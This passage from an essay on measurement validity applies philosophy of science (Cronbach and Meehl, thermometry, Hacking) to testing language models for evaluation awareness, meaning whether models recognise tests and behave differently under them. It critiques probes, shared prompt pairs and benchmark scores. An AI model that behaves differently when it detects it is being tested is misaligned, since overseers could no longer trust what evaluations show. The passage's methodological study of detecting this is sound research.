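Allan Franklin, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article and is Collins's main opponent in this dispute, replies that physicists had good reasons for rejecting Weber's claim. The critics put pulses of known energy into their own detectors and found them in the data. Weber could not detect such pulses, and neither could the critics when they used his method of analysis. They also applied his method to their own data and still found no waves. Weber had admitted to a programming error that produced false coincidences between his two detectors, and had once reported coincidences between data recorded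 four hours apart. By 1975, according to Nautilus, physicists agreed that his claim was unsubstantiated.

Collins answers that a pulse is only a substitute for a gravitational wave, and that Weber could have rejected the calibration. But Weber would then have had to explain why a detector that misses a pulse of known energy should respond to a wave, and other physicists could have tested his explanation. Calibration replaces the circle with a narrower assumption, that the substitute resembles the real thing in the ways that matter. Tests on model organisms rely on the same assumption, with a planted property in place of the pulse.

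Another of Franklin's examples is more borderline. The physicist Giacomo Morpurgo was looking for particles with one or two thirds of the electron's charge, but his apparatus first gave a continuous range of charges. He moved two plates further apart, obtained only whole multiples of the electron's charge, and reported that he had found no fractional charges. The sociologist Andrew Pickering sees this as adjusting apparatus and theory until they agree, while Franklin sees it as an ordinary check, because earlier experiments had established that charge comes in fixed units.

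Franklin's reply works here mainly because a continuous range of charges fitted neither of the hypotheses Morpurgo was comparing, so rejecting it favoured neither whole charges nor fractional ones. Continuing to adjust the plates because the results showed thirds would have been viciously circular. Likewise, a tester of AI systems can discard a run because the model produced gibberish, but not because it failed to treat exams differently.

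### Measuring without a standard

Psychologists study traits, such as anxiety, that have no agreed measure to check a new test against. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed judging a test by its place in a *nomological network*, a set of laws that connect the trait to other traits and to things people can observe.

"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes a hypothetical test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test may measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition, and further results can separate the two. Suppose the scores correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of the students' tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Ambition would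 then be a poor explanation of the scores.

When a prediction fails, the test may not measure the trait, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been badly designed. Cronbach and Meehl let researchers decide which of these to blame, but require them to test any revised theory on fresh data. Otherwise researchers could fit the theory to each failure and never be proved wrong. Under the same rule, someone who revises an explicit alignment map for race whenever names and universities turn out to have different effects would have to test each new map on fresh data.

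Cronbach and Meehl accept that several networks may be equally defensible for a time, and write that a construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct.'" Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have followed their advice, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a more specific check, measuring several traits, each by several unlike methods. Scores for the same trait from different methods should correlate, and more strongly than scores for different traits from the same method. Suppose a tester uses a probe and direct questions to score prompts for "is a test" and "is formal". If the two probe scores correlate at 0.8, while the probe and the questions correlate at only 0.2 on "is a test", the scores reflect the method more than the property.

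Tests of evaluation awareness have done poorly on the first half of this check. In the study of six open models, the probe's score barely correlated with the models' written remarks about being tested, though such remarks were rare. Agreement between the two methods would have made a confound specific to one of them less likely, but it would not have ruled out a confound that affects both.

Thermometers are the clearest case of measurement without a prior standard. To convert the height of a mercury column into a temperature, someone has to know how mercury expands as it warms, and to find that out they need a thermometer. The philosopher Hasok Chang describes how scientists got past this problem in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Cronbach and Meehl had sketched a similar history earlier.

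People first judged temperature by touch. Mercury columns roughly matched those judgments, and observers agreed closely on the readings. People also found regularities, such as samples of the same material melting at nearly the same reading. Later, the kinetic theory of heat explained why mercury expands. By then people trusted the thermometer more than touch, even though touch had given them their first reason to use it.

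Chang recounts how Victor Regnault found a way in the 1840s to compare kinds of thermometer without assuming that any of them was right. If one kind measures temperature correctly, any two thermometers of that kind must agree. Mercury thermometers made from different glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers were more consistent. The disagreement proved that some of the mercury thermometers were wrong, although air thermometers could still have been wrong despite their consistency.

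Noël's 36 ways of announcing a test allow a similar comparison. All of them were supposed to measure the same awareness, but it appeared to rise with model size under some and fall under others, so at least some of them were not measuring it.

The history of thermometers may be too encouraging, though. Touch, melting points and the pressure of gases all turned out to depend on one quantity, temperature. Nobody knows whether "being tested" is one quantity in a language model, and if it isn't, better tests will not converge on the same answer.

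### Dispositions and networks in AI testing

Voudouris and colleagues treat the capabilities and propensities of AI systems as dispositions. Like the fragility of a glass, they concern what would happen under certain conditions. A capability varies with the demands of a task, and a propensity varies with incentives. In both cases the tester should estimate a function:

p(v | π, θ)

A behaviour *v* has some probability given the relevant features of the situation, π, and the properties of the system, θ. The tester keeps the system fixed, varies π and records how that probability changes. For arithmetic, π might include the number of steps, digits and carries.

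By this standard, a single benchmark score measures very little. Voudouris and colleagues compare such scoring to measuring the temperature of a cup of tea by dipping eight things into it, including tubes of unknown liquid, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands, and counting how many react. Five reactions would give a temperature of "62.5%".

They also object to a common statistical remedy, item response theory, when researchers use it without a theory of what makes tasks hard. In its simplest form, a system with ability θ succeeds on an item of difficulty *b* with probability

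e^(θ − *b*) / (1 + e^(θ − *b*))

If researchers estimate a system's ability (θ) and an item's difficulty (*b*) from the same table of successes and failures, "difficult" means only that many systems failed the item. Adding other systems to the table can then change a system's measured ability.

Measuring π before the test prevents this vicious use of the results, but the proposal only restates the circularity objection as it applies to the choice of features. Varying a feature over a range can still expose a bad choice in a way that a single minimal pair can't. Suppose a tester records only the number of digits, and a model gets 98% of one batch of six-digit sums right but only 60% of another. If chance can't explain the gap, π must be missing something that affects the model's accuracy, perhaps the number of carries.

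In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) applies Cronbach and Meehl's idea to AI. Before writing a benchmark for reasoning, researchers should specify how reasoning relates to narrow tasks, such as continuing a sequence of numbers, and to other abilities. He suggests starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. Researchers would then check across many models whether reasoning scores rise with working-memory scores, as they should, and are unrelated to emotional-intelligence scores.

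Some studies suggest that language models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which the human theory does not lead us to expect. Either the benchmarks or the theory could be at fault. Freiesleben would often suspect the benchmarks first, because AI researchers are only beginning to validate them. Always suspecting the benchmarks first would protect the human theory from any evidence that it doesn't fit AI systems, but Freiesleben accepts that the theory may need to change.

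His account mostly avoids the circularity objection rather than answering it. He claims only that the human vocabulary may fit the pattern of scores, not that a model contains anything corresponding to reasoning, and the scores can show that the vocabulary doesn't fit. The pattern also describes a group of models, so it doesn't show how any one of them sorts its inputs. Reasoning and memory scores could rise together across 50 models simply because larger models do better at everything.

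### What the available interactions can settle

Joshi and colleagues argue that what researchers can discover about a model depends on how they can interact with it. A magnetised iron filing looks and weighs the same as an unmagnetised one, and only a magnet can distinguish them. Explanations form an *equivalence class* when no available interaction can tell them apart. The evidence can settle a question only if every explanation in the class implies the same answer.

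In the rule-counting example, the four rules that remain after the minimal pair form such a class. They make the same predictions for multiple-choice prompts but not for free-form ones, so the evidence settles only the multiple-choice case.

This approach answers part of the objection. The tester's choices limit the evidence, so the conclusion includes only what holds under every surviving explanation. But the tester still chooses the interactions and interprets the results, which is why Joshi and colleagues describe supervision as relocated rather than removed. An unlisted feature can also make the class larger than the tester thinks. Any incomplete list carries this risk, and new interactions can reduce it.

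*The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) makes the broadest charge, that every benchmark builds in a theory of the ability it is supposed to measure. It uses "circularity" for a process over time, in which developers optimise systems for a benchmark, people come to define the ability by what those systems do, and the benchmark then looks valid. The circularity objection is different because it would apply even to a test used once, on a system that nobody had optimised for it.

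His remedy is to work out which mechanism the claimed ability requires, and then ask whether a system without that mechanism could pass the test. He applies this to a proposal for machines that learn autonomously. He argues that some of the learning theories he thinks the proposal invokes require continuous feedback from the environment, but that the proposal's tests measure only performance on well-defined tasks.

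The objection about how to divide features also applies to this remedy, and it is harder to meet here. The tester now needs a theory of the mechanism as well as of the behaviour, and checking the new test requires knowing which systems have the mechanism. Kalaitzidis says researchers should reject his method if standard benchmarks predict behaviour in new conditions at least as well. That is a fair criterion, but an audit of one proposal does not test whether the method meets it.

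### When every method shares the same mistake

Suppose a probe, a set of questions and an interchange intervention all indicate that a model recognises tests. Their agreement is weak evidence if testers built all three from the same division between tests and ordinary use. This is a realistic worry, because three studies of evaluation awareness used the same 16 pairs of prompts. If the model divides its inputs differently, results based on those pairs can all mislead in the same way.

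In the calculation above, one positive result raised the probability of the hypothesis to 54%. A second method with the same confound would raise it only to 59%, and more such methods could never raise it past 60%, because each leaves the odds between the hypothesis and the unlisted feature at 3 to 2. The feature may also be one nobody has thought of, as in Goodman's riddle.

The best reply comes from the philosopher Ian Hacking's work on microscopes. Biologists see the same pattern of dense bodies in cells through ordinary, fluorescence and electron microscopes. Hacking argued that it would be a preposterous coincidence if such different physical processes all produced the same false pattern. We need a theory of light and of microscopes to call the processes different, but that theory has support that does not depend on what is inside cells, so relying on it is not circular.

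Testers can apply this reply by choosing methods that would fail for different reasons. Suppose a new method is 90% likely to give a positive result if the model sorts prompts by whether they are tests, and 10% likely otherwise, even if the model uses the unlisted feature. One positive result would raise the probability of the hypothesis from 54% to 91%. For evaluation awareness, the new method might use prompts from new sources, written by people who have never seen the existing pairs. It might also measure how hard the model tries, or how often it refuses, instead of what the model writes about tests.

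Cronbach and Meehl give an example of how varied such evidence can be. Researchers derived one scale of a personality questionnaire from hospital patients diagnosed as psychopathic. Hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors and high school dropouts also scored high on it, and clinicians familiar with the scale would have predicted all of these results. A rival account of what the scale measures must also explain why all these groups score high. The more the successful predictions differ from one another, the less likely it is that an equally good rival exists.

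People still have to judge how different the methods are, and they may all overlook the same feature. But for that feature to explain the results of varied tests, it would have to occur together with "is a test" across different sources, authors, formats and kinds of behaviour. The 16 pairs and the benchmarks researchers have used with them are not yet varied enough to make this unlikely.
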